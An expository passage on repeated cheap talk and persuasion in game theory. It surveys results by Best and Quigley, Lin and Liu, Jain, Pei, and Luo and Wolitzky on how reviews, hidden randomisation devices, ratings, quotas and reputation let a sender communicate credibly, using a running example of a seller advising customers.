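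The proof that the sender can do no better generalises the lucky coin argument. A sender who always sent the least valuable message the rule allows would lose nothing, so his payoff cannot exceed what those messages earn. He reaches this bound if receivers respond to each more valuable message with just enough babbling to cancel its advantage, and to any message outside the rule with babbling for ever.

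A seller who recommends every good product and half of the bad ones earns a different payoff in each setting. Under commitment he earns the average payoff over all his messages, which is 2/3. In the repeated game he earns the payoff from his worst message in each state, which is 1 when the product is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 1/3. In a single round of cheap talk he earns only the payoff from the worst message he ever sends, which is 0.

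The sender therefore earns as much in the repeated game as under commitment when the average payoff across the messages sent in each state equals the lowest. This holds if the sender's best binding rule never randomises. Best and Quigley call such a rule *partitional*, meaning that each state always produces the same message, although several states may share one. The payoffs would also match if two messages sent in one state happened to earn exactly the same, but Best and Quigley show that this is exceptional. *Honestly Dishonest*, an early draft (Best and Quigley, 2016), states the condition as honest reporting being the sender's best policy. "Honest" has a broad meaning here, since a sender who is deliberately vague in the same way every time also qualifies.

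Suppose that in the running example quality can instead lie anywhere between 0 and 3, with every value equally likely, while the price stays at 2. A customer who knows nothing expects a value of 1.5 and declines. The seller's best binding rule is to recommend every good worth more than 1, since those goods are worth 2 on average and the customer is just willing to buy. He sells two goods in three without randomizing. In the repeated game, customers with accurate reviews can see when he recommends a good worth less than 1 and ignore him from then on. Recommending such a good earns him 1 but loses him later sales worth 2/3 a round, so he follows the rule if δ is at least 3/5. He then gets his full commitment payoff, and customers never have to punish him. With only two qualities, no cutoff can separate some bad goods from others, so he has to pick at random which of them to recommend.

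Best and Quigley apply the result to central banks. In a model by Wataru Tamura, a bank's best announcement policy withholds some information but does not randomise. A patient bank could therefore sustain it without formal commitment, if the public could later see exactly what the bank knew at the time. Published minutes reveal this only roughly. In the 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* version of their paper, Best and Quigley conclude that with fully public feedback, persuasion "frequently requires inefficient on-path punishment", even when monitoring is perfect.

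The bound limits the possible payoffs but does not predict which one will occur. Babbling in every round remains an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that, for their class of games, every payoff between the floor and the cap is possible if the long-run player is patient enough. They tentatively suggest that her favorite equilibrium is a natural candidate for the one that will be played. This does little to predict the seller's behavior, because he gets 1/3 whether he is honest or lies half the time. The customers get 1/3 if he is honest and nothing if he lies half the time.

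Differences between customers can break the tie. Best and Quigley consider customers who each have a private alternative to buying, so their thresholds vary smoothly around 1/2. A more convincing "high" then sells more often. After punishments, the seller keeps only what he earns on good products, so as long as few customers would buy uninformed, he does best by being honest, which makes his message most convincing. A seller with a binding rule would still recommend some bad products.

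### What the result assumes

Every step depends on there being another customer the seller wants to keep, so a known last round would also weaken the threat in earlier rounds.

The customers also know what the seller wants and that he doesn't mind lying in itself. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) instead gives the sender a cost of lying that only he knows. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) mentions private lying costs, and the possibility that some senders are committed to a rule, among the ways a repeated game can replace commitment. In both cases customers can learn something about the seller himself from the record, which they never can in Best and Quigley's game.

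The cap depends on each customer playing only once. She will reject any recommendation that leaves her belief below 1/2, whatever anyone promises for later rounds, so the seller can sell bad goods only by randomly mixing them with good ones. As Fudenberg and colleagues explain, when all players are long-run, the threat of punishment can generally support the desired play without randomising, so it no longer matters that the coin is hidden.

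A shared prior matters less for honest messages than for the binding rule. An honest "high" makes any customer certain, whatever her prior. The prior still matters for the punishment, because if customers wrongly believed that most goods were good, they would buy from a seller even after they stopped listening to him, and he could lie freely.

The assumption that quality is drawn afresh each round keeps the punishment constant. If good products tended to follow good ones, a customer who had just read an excellent review might buy without listening to the seller, so disbelief would do the seller little harm in that round. But persistence can also help customers detect lies. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, which allows the state to persist, points out that receivers can then test whether the order of the messages fits the way the state moves, and so catch some lies that would leave the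 overall frequencies unchanged.

Finally, customers need to learn from reviews what past goods were like. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, shows that without such feedback the repeated game is equivalent to a single round in which the sender can also destroy some of his own payoff, up to a limit. For a sender who wants the same decision in every state, this adds nothing to cheap talk.

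In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, such a sender gets his full commitment payoff because the receivers enforce a quota. In the running example, the seller may say "high" for two-thirds of the goods in each long block of rounds, and customers treat any "high" beyond that as "low". His total sales in the block are fixed, so he gains nothing by praising a low-quality good instead of a high-quality one.

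But the seller does gain slightly by making his sales sooner. Best and Quigley object that under such a quota, an impatient seller would use the whole allowance on the earliest customers, who would expect this and ignore him. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows no gain from deviating, so even a small gain from selling early undoes the quota. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* uses uniform equilibrium, which tolerates arbitrarily small gains from deviating, and a patient seller's gain from selling early is that small.

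## Records that reveal only part of the past

When customers can read the whole record, the seller in the running example earns at most 1/3 a round, half of what he would earn with a binding rule. Part of the loss arises because later customers cannot tell a lie that is part of his strategy from one that breaks it, so they have to punish both. If reviews are unreliable, reviewers' mistakes also reduce his earnings. Hiding the right part of the past reduces both losses.

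### A coin under a cup

Best and Quigley deal with planned lies by adding a coin to the game. At the start of each round, the seller shakes a coin in a cup, turns the cup over and peeks underneath. The customer watches but cannot see the coin. The seller then learns the quality of the good and sends his message, and the customer buys or declines. After deciding, she lifts the cup and records the result of the coin toss beside her review, where every later customer can read it.

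The seller says "high" about every good product. About a bad one, he says "high" if the coin lands heads and "low" if it lands tails. A customer who hears "high" doesn't know how the coin landed, so to her he is following the best rule he could commit to, and she buys. Later customers know how it landed. They ignore a bad review that follows "high" and heads, because his strategy includes that lie. If a bad review follows "high" and tails, they never believe him again.

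With accurate reviews, a patient seller never tells the forbidden lie, so the punishment never happens and he earns 2/3 a round, as much as under a binding rule. A forbidden lie would earn him 1 today but lose him 2/3 in every later round, so he avoids it if δ is at least 3/5. Honesty under a full record requires δ of at least 3/4, because an honest seller has less income to lose.

The cup must be lifted, but only after the customer decides. A customer who saw heads before deciding would know that "high" meant nothing, and would decline. If nobody ever lifted the cup, later customers would again punish every lie. The seller cannot report the coin himself, since he would always say heads.

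The division of the gains depends on the coin's bias. If heads comes up one time in four, the seller earns 1/2 a round and the customers earn 1/6. With the same amount of lying and no coin, the seller earned 1/3 and the customers 1/9, so both sides gain from the coin. With a fair coin the customers earn nothing, and they would be better off with an honest seller.

In the general version, the seller sees a random number between 0 and 1, which allows any probability of lying. Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can then get whatever a binding rule would give him, as long as that beats his worst single-round payoff and receivers learn the true state after each round. Only the sender has to be long-lived. Running the device requires no knowledge of the product, and they suggest that a time-lock safe or a blockchain could replace the cup.

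A sender who talks to many receivers at once does not need the coin. In Best and Quigley's example, a boss knows whether a project is good and wants the team to work on it. The prior that it is good is again 1/3. Each worker's effort benefits the whole team, but her own share of that benefit outweighs her effort only if the project is good, so she works only if she is at least 50 per cent sure that it is. The boss privately tells everyone "good" when the project is good, and tells a random half of the team "good" when it is bad. Each worker who hears "good" is then just willing to work. Total output later shows how many people worked, so the team would notice if the boss misled more than half of them. In a team of four, the average worker earns 2 a round under this scheme and 5/3 under an honest boss.

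Mistaken reviews still hurt the seller, but less than they would without the coin. Customers punish a bad review only when the coin showed tails, so with a fair coin half of the undeserved bad reviews do him no harm. If *r* is again the probability that a review is right, his average payoff is 2/3 − (1 − *r*)/(6*r*), which is 0.65 when *r* is 0.9 and 0.56 when *r* is 0.6.

### A rating and a hidden test date

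A single bad review is weak evidence when reviewers make mistakes, but mistakes average out over thousands of reviews. Best and Quigley therefore add a *review aggregator*, such as a trading site, which collects the reviews and shows customers only a rating of good or bad.

1. The seller starts with a good rating, which lasts for *T* customers.
2. The site then counts their bad reviews. If there are fewer than *X*, the rating stays good for another *T* customers.
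3. If there are *X* or more, the rating turns bad for *Z* rounds, after which the seller starts afresh with a good one.
4. Each customer sees the current rating and hears the seller's message. She does not see the reviews, and she does not know when the next test comes. The seller does know.

Customers follow the seller's advice while the rating is good. While it is bad, he babbles and they ignore him.

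Suppose that reviews are right nine times in ten, there are *T* = 30,000 customers, and the seller plans to recommend every good product and 45 per cent of the bad ones. He will recommend about 10,000 good products and 9,000 bad ones. About 1,000 of the good ones and 8,100 of the bad ones will get bad reviews, for a total of about 9,100 with a standard deviation of about 80. If *X*, the limit on bad reviews, is 9,500, his chance of failing through bad luck is below one in a million. If he instead recommended half of the bad products, he would get about 10,000 bad reviews and almost certainly fail. A large *T* is essential because with 3,000 customers and a limit of 950, a seller who kept to the plan would fail about 6 per cent of the time.

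The bad phase must be long enough to deter the seller from saying "high" to everybody, which would raise sales in a good phase from 19,000 to 30,000. Cancelling the income from those 11,000 extra sales takes a bad phase of at least 17,400 rounds.

Late in a good phase, a seller who is well below the limit recommends everything, because a few more bad reviews cannot hurt him. A customer who knew she had arrived at such a moment would decline, but she could be anywhere in the phase, so she can only treat "high" as an average recommendation. Even if the seller reaches the limit exactly, he recommends about 9,400 bad products along with the 10,000 good ones, so "high" is right 51 per cent of the time and she buys. Best and Quigley formalize her uncertainty by letting the site shuffle the order of the customers, so that each is equally likely to have any place in the phase. A site could also vary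 the length of the phases at random.

The same test would not work if customers saw every review and knew the test date. They would decline whenever they saw that the seller could lie and still pass, and the seller would again bear a loss for each reviewer's mistake. Withholding the reviews until the test generally does not solve this, because a customer who can count the rounds may still work out when the seller is free to lie.

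Best and Quigley prove that a rating of this kind can bring payoffs arbitrarily close to those under a binding rule, provided the reviews are even slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The table shows the most that a very patient seller can earn per round in the running example.

| Accuracy of reviews, *r* | Customers see the whole record | Whole record and a fair coin | Rating only (upper limit) |
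|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The customers may also gain, depending on *X*. When *r* is 0.9, a limit slightly above one bad review for every ten recommendations keeps the seller almost always honest. Each side then earns close to 1/3, compared with 0.30 under the full record. A limit just below one in two gives the seller nearly 2/3 and the customers almost nothing. When *r* is 0.6, the full record wastes so much that both sides can gain a lot. If the rating lets the seller lie about a quarter of his bad products, he earns nearly 1/2 and the customers nearly 1/6, where each had 0.11 before. But when reviews are perfect, honesty under the full record wastes nothing, so a rating can help the seller only by making the customers worse off. Best and Quigley consider a site that takes a share of the sellers' profits but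 still needs customers. The more readily customers leave when they earn too little, the closer to honesty the site sets the limit.

The result requires a very patient seller. In the example above, he has to care about sales tens of thousands of rounds away, and the proof uses even longer punishments. If the proof allows one failure in a hundred, the bad phase is 400 times as long as the good one. Shorter phases might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish how short they can be. The customers, however, can all be short-run.

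The site must also stick to its rule, and the reviews must not reach customers some other way. Best and Quigley argue that this is a weaker commitment than a binding rule for the seller, since the site knows nothing about the products and only decides how to summarise what reviewers have reported. It could publish the reviews after each good phase so that anyone could check that it had followed its rule. As with a full record, babbling remains an equilibrium, so the right rating makes a better outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

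### Counting messages when nobody learns the truth

An investor may never learn whether she got the best advice available, and a patient may never learn whether he needed the treatment. If reviews carry no information about the state, later receivers can only check how often the sender sent each message.

In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated American brokerages, made them disclose how their recommendations were distributed. According to the studies that Best and Quigley cite, the proportion of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 per cent to 51 per cent almost immediately and to 42 per cent by the following year, and share prices began to react more strongly to each "buy".

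Best and Quigley explain this with a model in which a brokerage advises many clients. Each client's investment is good with probability 1/3, and the brokerage wants everyone to buy. Clients who can see the overall share of "buy" messages can enforce a *quota* of two in three by ignoring the brokerage if it sends more. With 300 clients, it sends "buy" to the 100 whose investments are good and to 100 others, so each client who receives the message believes the investment has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and buys. The explanation fits the figures, but regulators reformed stock research in other ways at about the same time, and Best and Quigley admit that they do not see how to test it on the actual reform.

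The brokerage could cheat without breaking the quota by sending "buy" to the 200 clients who should not buy and leaving out the 100 who should. But it would still make 200 sales, so it has nothing to gain. In *Credible Persuasion*, Xiao Lin and Ce Liu build a general theory on this observation. They call a sender's rule *credible* if he cannot gain from any change that leaves the overall distribution of messages the same. If he cares only about what the receiver does, every rule is credible, and he can do as well as under full commitment just by fixing and publishing how often he sends each message.

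The result changes if the seller cares which goods he sells. Lin and Liu's used-car dealer has 100 cars, 30 of them good. He gets 2 from every sale, and an unsold car is worth 1 to him if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Buyers will buy a car only if they are at least 50 per cent sure it is good. With a binding rule, he would pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and earn 120. If buyers see only that he passes 60 cars and fails 40, he can instead fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. He still earns 120 from sales, and he keeps 30 good cars worth 1 each, for a total of 150.

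Buyers who understand this will not buy. If cars with some label sold, at least half of them would have to be good, and some bad cars would have to carry another label that does not sell. The dealer would then gain 1 by swapping the labels of a good car that sells and a bad car that does not. The labels can therefore carry no useful information, and with a prior of 30 per cent nobody buys.

A school that grades its students has the opposite incentive. In Lin and Liu's example, the school gets a payoff of 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when the employer hires a weak one. Swapping a strong student for a weak one would lower its payoff by 1, so it follows the rule it would have committed to.

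| Sender | Gain if the receiver accepts, good state | Gain if the receiver accepts, bad state | What a quota achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller in the running example | 1 | 1 | the full commitment payoff, since swaps change nothing |
| Used-car dealer | 1 | 2 | no sales |
| School | 2 | 1 | the full commitment payoff, since swaps cost the school |

The seller in the running example is exactly indifferent to whether the product he sells is good. If he put even a slight value on keeping a good product, he would be in the dealer's position and the quota would be useless. If he slightly preferred his good products to sell, perhaps to avoid complaints, he would have a positive reason to follow the rule instead of merely no reason to break it. So quotas do work for a sender who is indifferent to the state, but the result is fragile, and in any application it matters whether he has a slight preference,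 and in which direction.

Lin and Liu's model has one round and no long-lived players. The receiver knows the intended rule and sees the whole distribution of messages. If that distribution differs from the promised one, she can assume that the messages mean nothing. Grades fit this model well, and an early draft of *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* gives the example of a professor whose university requires that exactly one student in ten gets an A.

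Quotas can also help a sender who has several options. The think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms could get a payoff of 1 from cheap talk. Under a quota, it may recommend reform 2, its favourite, two times in three. Its advice is the same as before, but the lawmaker can now pass reform 2 whenever the think tank recommends it, instead of half the time. The think tank's payoff rises to 5/3, the same as with full commitment.

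### Enforcing a quota over time

When messages arrive one at a time, someone must enforce the quota before all of them have been counted. In Atulya Jain's *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, a single receiver who stays in the game forever enforces it. She never learns the state, and the sender never learns her actions.

In the running example, a block of 300 rounds allows 200 "high" messages and 100 "low" ones. She treats any "high" beyond the first 200 as "low" and declines, and any "low" beyond the first 100 as "high" and buys. She therefore buys exactly 200 times per block, whatever he says.

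The buyer seldom needs to override a seller who sticks to the best binding rule. His count of "high" messages varies a little by chance, so in a block of 300 messages she overrides six or seven on average, or about 2 per cent. In a block of 30,000 she overrides about 65, or 0.2 per cent.

But the customer loses by overriding the seller, which she does about three times in 300 rounds, when she buys a product just after he has truthfully told her it is bad. This lowers her average payoff by about 0.01 a round, and by less with longer blocks. A short-run customer would lose 1 in the only round she plays, so she would refuse. This is why the customer has to be long-lived. Even a long-lived customer would do slightly better by refusing, since the seller cannot see her decision and so cannot react to it. But if she always refused, the seller would have no incentive to keep to the quota.

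Her small losses are another reason why Jain's result needs approximate equilibrium. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, require exact equilibrium, under which repetition does not help the seller. Which result is the better guide depends on whether people actually accept a 1 per cent loss to keep a rule going, a question about behaviour that neither theorem settles.

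The seller's gain from selling early is small too. If he uses his whole allowance in the first 200 rounds of a 300-round block, the discounted value of his sales rises by about 5 per cent at δ = 0.999 and by 0.05 per cent at δ = 0.99999. Jain fixes the block length and then assumes players are patient enough that such gains are negligible.

Early selling still undermines a quota when short-run customers don't know the date. A seller who says "high" to the first 200 customers regardless of quality is right one time in three, so a customer who doesn't know her place in the block still declines. The review aggregator avoids this problem because its test limits how many bad products the seller can recommend, whereas a quota limits only his total recommendations.

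A quota could in principle count early sales more heavily, so that the seller no longer cared when he made them. Best and Quigley object that setting the weights would require knowing his discount factor exactly. If he were even slightly more impatient than assumed, he would want to say "high" in every round.

Analyzing the messages more cleverly also cannot replace feedback when each round's state is drawn afresh. Jain proves that in this case patient players can reach only the payoffs that some quota, or a rotation among several quotas, would support. So a used-car dealer whose buyers never learn which cars were good will sell nothing, however long his record of messages and however patient he is.

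## A known last round and doubts about the sender's honesty

Ratings, quotas and threats of disbelief all work because the seller could lose later customers. Laboratory versions of the game run for 10 or 20 rounds, and a known last round can stop all three from working in every earlier round.

### How trust unravels

Suppose the running example lasts exactly ten rounds, and everyone knows this and knows that the seller cares only about sales. Round ten is then a single round of cheap talk. The customer doesn't buy, even if the seller has always been honest, because she knows that he would call any good "high". In round nine the seller therefore has no future sales to protect, so he would lie there too. The ninth customer can work this out, so she declines. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round, so no customer buys. The seller and the customers get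 nothing, whereas honest messages would have brought them 10/3 each over the ten rounds.

A game known to last a thousand rounds would unravel in the same way, but a game that ends by chance need not. If another round follows each one with probability 3/4, the game lasts only four rounds on average, but the seller weighs the future as he would with a discount factor of 3/4, which is barely enough for honesty.

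The argument also requires every equilibrium of the last round to give the same payoffs. This is true for the seller with one good, who has nothing to lose in that round. The think tank with two reforms, however, can get 1 or 0 in a single round, depending on which equilibrium the players expect, so it has something to lose even at the end.

### A small chance that the seller is honest

Backward induction fails if customers are not quite certain that the seller is selfish. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, trace this idea to Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982). In such models, there is a small probability that a player is a type who always acts in a fixed way, and a rational player can gain by imitating that type. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied this to a receiver who does not know the sender's motives.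 The sender is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy who behaves like a friend until he gains more by deceiving the receiver.

Let *h* be the probability that the seller is honest, meaning that he always reports the true quality. Suppose quality becomes public after every round, whether or not the customer buys.

In the last round a selfish seller says "high" about everything. Good products always get the message, and bad ones get it only from the selfish type, so the customer's posterior after "high" is

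(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − *h*)).

This reaches 1/2 when *h* is at least 1/2. Below that she declines.

Now there is a round before it, and the second sale is worth *K* times the first. The price and both values are scaled up together, so the threshold stays at 1/2. A selfish seller with a bad product in round one can lie, which earns him 1 if the customer buys but exposes him, so he earns nothing in round two. Or he can say "low", earn nothing in round one and hope to earn *K* in round two.

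If *h* is above 1/2, the second customer will buy from any seller who has not been caught lying. A seller who is willing to lie therefore tells the first customer the truth and lies to the second when *K* is greater than 1, but lies to the first customer when *K* is less than 1.

When *h* is between 1/4 and 1/2, a selfish seller has to randomise. If selfish sellers always told the truth in round one, a truthful "low" would reveal nothing about the seller, *h* would stay below 1/2, and the second customer would decline, so he would do better to lie at once. If they always lied in round one, a truthful "low" would prove that the seller was honest and he could sell anything in round two, so he would do better to tell the truth. With *h* = 0.4 and *K* = 2, he lies about a bad product a third of the time in equilibrium. A truthful "low" then raises *h* to 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, which makes the second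 customer indifferent, and that customer buys half the time. Telling the truth therefore earns the seller an expected 1/2 × 2 = 1, the same as lying.

If *h* is below 1/4, nobody buys in either round. A truthful "low" raises *h* to *h* divided by the probability that a seller tells the truth about a bad product. For *h* to rise from below 1/4 to 1/2, that probability would have to be less than 1/2. Sellers would then send "high" for more than half of all bad products, and the first customer would decline.

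So the seller needs a reputation *h* of 1/2 with one round left, and only 1/4 with two rounds left. Each further round halves the requirement, because a truthful "low" can at most double *h* while customers are still willing to buy. With ten rounds left he needs about 1/1,000, and with twenty about 1/1,000,000.

Suppose that the chance that the seller is honest is 1 per cent, all sales are worth the same and nobody discounts. In a ten-round game, a selfish seller is then certain to tell the truth in the first two rounds and earns an average total of 2. In a twenty-round game, he is certain to tell the truth in the first twelve rounds and earns an average total of 5.3, compared with 6.7 for a seller whom customers knew to be honest. If customers were sure that he was selfish, they would buy nothing in either game.

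If the prior is that only one product in ten is good, customers tolerate far fewer lies, so each truthful "low" is weaker evidence that the seller is honest. It raises *h* by at most an eighth, and in a ten-round game he needs a reputation of about 31 per cent to sell anything.

All of this assumes that the honest type acts mechanically. Mathevet and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which the good type wants what the receiver wants and also cares about being believed later, while the bad type always wants the same action. Because the good type tries to look different from the bad one, no information gets through. For example, an honest seller might call a good product bad to avoid seeming dishonest.

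Dishonesty is also harder to detect if honest senders make mistakes. In a model by Bénabou and Laroque, which Mathevet and colleagues compare with their own, a financial journalist gets imperfect information about an asset and can trade against readers he misleads. A wrong tip may be an honest error, so he can deceive his readers more than once before he loses his reputation.

### A type who lies at a fixed rate

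In a long game, the chance that the seller is always honest allows communication to start but does not raise the limit of 1/3 on the seller's average payoff per round. The total of 5.3 over twenty rounds averages less than 1/3, and the average approaches 1/3 as the game gets longer. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, notes that the same limit applies to a patient sender in an endless game, as long as the types he might imitate never randomise.

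Mathevet and colleagues let a selfish seller imitate a committed one, who calls every good product "high" and calls a bad one "high" with a fixed probability *b*. In the running example, *b* must be below 1/2 for customers to trust him. A selfish seller who copies this rule and is believed earns 1/3 + 2*b*/3 a round, which approaches the commitment payoff of 2/3 as *b* approaches 1/2. A 1992 theorem by Fudenberg and Levine implies that a patient enough seller earns almost this much in every equilibrium.

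The guarantee rules out babbling, which remained possible in every version of the game without hidden types. If customers expect babbling and the seller follows the committed type's rule anyway, each truthful "low" surprises them and raises the probability they give to that type, so the surprises cannot go on for ever. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) bounds the expected number of rounds in which customers' predictions are off by more than η at 2 ln(1/μ)/η², where μ is the initial probability of the committed type. With η = 0.1, the bound is about 920 rounds if μ is 1 per cent and about 2,760 if μ is one in a million.

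A very patient seller can ignore a few thousand rounds, but a seller with δ = 0.999 cannot, because the first 920 rounds carry 60 per cent of the weight in his payoff. The bound may be far from the number of rounds that real customers would need, but as it stands the theorem gives no guarantee for a game of 20 rounds.

It also doesn't show how the seller behaves. Mathevet and colleagues work this out for the seller's best equilibrium, partly by computation, and find three ranges of reputation. When his reputation is very high, he lies about every bad product and customers still buy. In the middle range he randomises, and a lie lowers his reputation by exactly enough to keep him indifferent. When his reputation is low, that loss is too small to deter him, so play after a lie must also move to an equilibrium that is worse for him than his reputation alone would require.

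The selfish seller can exceed the cap of 1/3 because of what happens in the middle range of reputations. Without hidden types, rounds of babbling have to cancel the gain from each lie, and those rounds lose sales. With hidden types, a lie lowers his reputation and a truthful "low" raises it again, so trade doesn't have to stop. As δ approaches 1, the middle range spreads over almost all reputations, and the selfish seller lies about half of his bad products there, whatever the committed type's rate.

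The selfish seller's reputation tends to fall because he lies more often than the committed type he imitates. If the committed type lies about one bad product in four, each lie is twice as likely to come from the selfish seller, and each truthful "low" is 1.5 times as likely to come from the committed type. It takes about 1.7 truthful "low" messages to make up for one lie, so he can lie about 37 per cent of his bad products and keep his reputation steady. He then earns 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.37 = 0.58 a round. Lying more would not raise his payoff, because the loss of reputation would offset the gain.

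The table applies the same calculation to other types, for a very patient seller in the running example.

| Share of bad products the committed type calls "high" | Seller's payoff in every equilibrium, at least | Seller's payoff in his best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| one in ten | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| one in four | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| four in ten | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| just under half | 0.67 | 0.67 |

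Mathevet and colleagues' results on behaviour assume, without proof, that the best payoff rises with reputation and that a patient seller with a better reputation lies more. In their computations, the first assumption held at every setting. The second held at all but one of the settings with patient sellers, and that exception may be a computational artefact.

The last row of the table can be misleading for a seller of ordinary patience. If the committed type lies almost as often as the selfish seller wants to, a truthful "low" hardly improves the seller's reputation, because the two types' messages look so alike. He then has little reason to tell the truth, and he earns little more than 1/3 unless his reputation is extremely high. Mathevet and colleagues found that, at δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95 and at every reputation up to 0.85, the seller did better when the committed type lied 20 per cent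 of the time than when it lied 30 per cent.

### A private cost of lying

A seller type that follows a lottery forever, regardless of his payoff, is implausible. Pei's paper, the published version of the 2020 draft about private lying costs, assumes instead that every seller is rational but bears a psychological cost *c* whenever his recommendation is false. A sale is worth 1 to the seller. The cost is the same in every round and only the seller knows it. Customers see all past recommendations and qualities.

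If customers knew *c*, and it was below 1, the seller could earn at most 1/3 a round. When they don't know it, let *C* be the highest cost that they consider possible, and suppose that it too is below 1, so that every type would lie to a trusting customer. Pei proves that the most a very patient seller can earn in the running example is

1/3 + (*C* − *c*)/(2 + *C*).

A seller who doesn't mind lying at all can earn up to 0.38 if *C* is 0.1, 0.53 if it is 0.5, and 0.64 if it is 0.9. As *C* approaches 1, each type's maximum payoff approaches what he would earn from his best binding rule. The most scrupulous type gets only 1/3, since he has nobody more trustworthy to imitate.

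The old cap fails because a seller can benefit from the trust that other types' honesty creates. With a single known type, customers buy only if the seller sometimes says "low" about bad products, so he must be willing to do so. With several possible types, a customer may buy because a scrupulous seller would probably have warned her about a bad product, even though an unscrupulous seller strictly prefers to lie.

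In Pei's construction, play starts with a long learning phase. All types of seller randomise, and the scrupulous ones tell the truth slightly more often, so each lie lowers the seller's reputation a little and each truthful "low" raises it. The phase ends when customers become sure that he is the most scrupulous type or when he has lied too often. In each later round, either he is honest and customers trust him or his messages carry no information, and he never sells a bad product again. The first phase can last longer when the seller is more patient, which is why lies that eventually stop can still raise his average payoff.

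This result is weaker than the one for committed types because it gives the best equilibrium payoff but doesn't rule out bad equilibria. Pei calls it a proof of concept because such equilibria are very hard to construct outside his special game.

Now let some types have a cost above 1. Pei calls these types *ethical*, because they would rather lose a sale than lie to make it. One might expect the selfish types to gain from the chance of being mistaken for them, and they can, but a very high cost spoils this. If sellers can send only recommendations, the selfish types can reach their commitment payoffs exactly when

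*C* × (*c*\* − 1) ≤ 2,

where *c*\* is the lowest cost among the ethical types and *C* is again the highest cost of all. With a single ethical type whose cost is 1.5, the left side is 0.75 and the condition holds. If customers also think that a cost of 5 is possible, it rises to 2.5 and the condition fails.

A selfish seller can profit from lies only while customers still think he may be ethical, so some ethical type must sometimes lie too. Because that type dislikes lying, the equilibrium has to reward his lies and penalise his truthful warnings. A type with an extreme aversion to lying stays honest whatever the reward, and he earns well by doing so. The milder ethical type can copy him and do nearly as well, so he stops lying too, and customers then know that any liar is selfish. The mere possibility of the extreme type therefore prevents selfish sellers from profiting from lies. Making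 an ethical seller more probable does not change the condition if the possible strengths of his aversion to lying stay the same.

The problem disappears if the seller can also send a costless message in the first round saying whether he is ethical. Ethical sellers say so and are honest from then on, while the others play the equilibrium of the game without ethical types.

### When customers never learn whether old messages were true

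Both models let customers compare old messages with the truth. Luo and Wolitzky study reputation when customers see only the messages. They start from deterrence, where a threat to shoot intruders works only if people who stop expect to be spared. Observers who know only that a guard has fired half the time cannot tell whether he fires at attackers or at random.

The seller has the same difficulty. Under his best binding rule he says "high" two times in three, but a seller who says "high" that often without looking at the goods leaves the same record. Customers should ignore the second seller, so the 1992 theorem guarantees nothing here.

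Luo and Wolitzky show that the guarantee returns if the rule the seller wants to be known for is *confound-defeating*, meaning that it is strictly the best for him among all rules that send each message as often as it does. Under pure cheap talk it is not, because he doesn't care which products he praises. Even a slight dislike of lying is enough to change this. Out of 300 products, the best binding rule puts "high" on 100 bad ones, while the random rule puts it on about 133. A seller who dislikes lying would therefore never choose the random rule, and customers know that. Once they are convinced of how often he says "high", they can infer which rule he uses.

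Their application is Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. If the prosecutor slightly dislikes recommending the conviction of an innocent defendant, and the judges think he might be committed to the best rule, then a patient prosecutor gets close to the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The result extends to any rule that sends higher messages in higher states under some ordering of messages and states, including every rule that never randomises. However, it depends on the direction of the sender's slight preference. If customers were nearly sure that the seller slightly preferred to pass off bad products, as the used-car dealer does, he would sell almost nothing.

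### What customers must know about the types

In the short game with an honest type, the exact probability of honesty matters because behaviour changes at 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The seller must also know what customers believe. Suppose he thinks they put *h* at 0.6 when they actually put it at 0.4. In the two-round game with *K* = 2, he tells the truth about a bad product in round one. If customers know that a seller with this belief always does so, they learn nothing from it, and the second customer declines. The exact probability matters less over more rounds. With ten rounds, raising the chance of honesty from 1 to 2 per cent increases the selfish seller's total only from 2 to 2.3.

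For a very patient seller, neither the guarantee for committed types nor Pei's formula depends on how likely each type is, but both depend on which types customers consider possible. A committed type to which customers give zero probability cannot help the seller, however long the game, and in Pei's model a one-in-a-billion chance of an extremely scrupulous seller can change the answer. The rarer a type is, the more patient the seller must be for its probability not to matter.

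Relative probabilities matter again when customers cannot check old messages and two committed types leave the same record. Suppose one type lies about a quarter of the bad products and another says "high" at random, so both say "high" half the time. The customer buys only if the first type is at least as likely as the second. Under Luo and Wolitzky's formula, a patient seller with a tiny lying cost is guaranteed nearly 0.5 a round if only the first type exists, about 0.4 if the first type is nine times as likely as the second, and nothing if the two are equally likely.

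These results don't require customers to know one another's strategies. Luo and Wolitzky point out that the older reputation results require only two rounds of discarding strategies that could never be worth playing, and that theirs require three. But customers do need to know how reliable the record is. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) constructs examples in which the long-run player knows how accurate the feedback is and the short-run players do not. In some equilibria, the long-run player gets much less than his commitment payoff, even when he may be a type committed to his ideal action.

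## The same receiver in every round

A customer who faces the same seller in every round has more options than one who buys only once. She can reject a good offer today to make him behave better later, or accept a bad one to reward him for admitting that it was bad. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Steven Kivinen and Christoph Kuzmics) gives the television comedy *Yes Minister* as an example of such a relationship, because the politician depends for years on an official whom he cannot fire and who knows more than he does.

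### Three equilibria of the running example

If the seller sees whether the customer buys, and the customer learns the quality of whatever she has bought, then the customer needs no public reviews.

Babbling in every round is still an equilibrium, and it still earns both players nothing.

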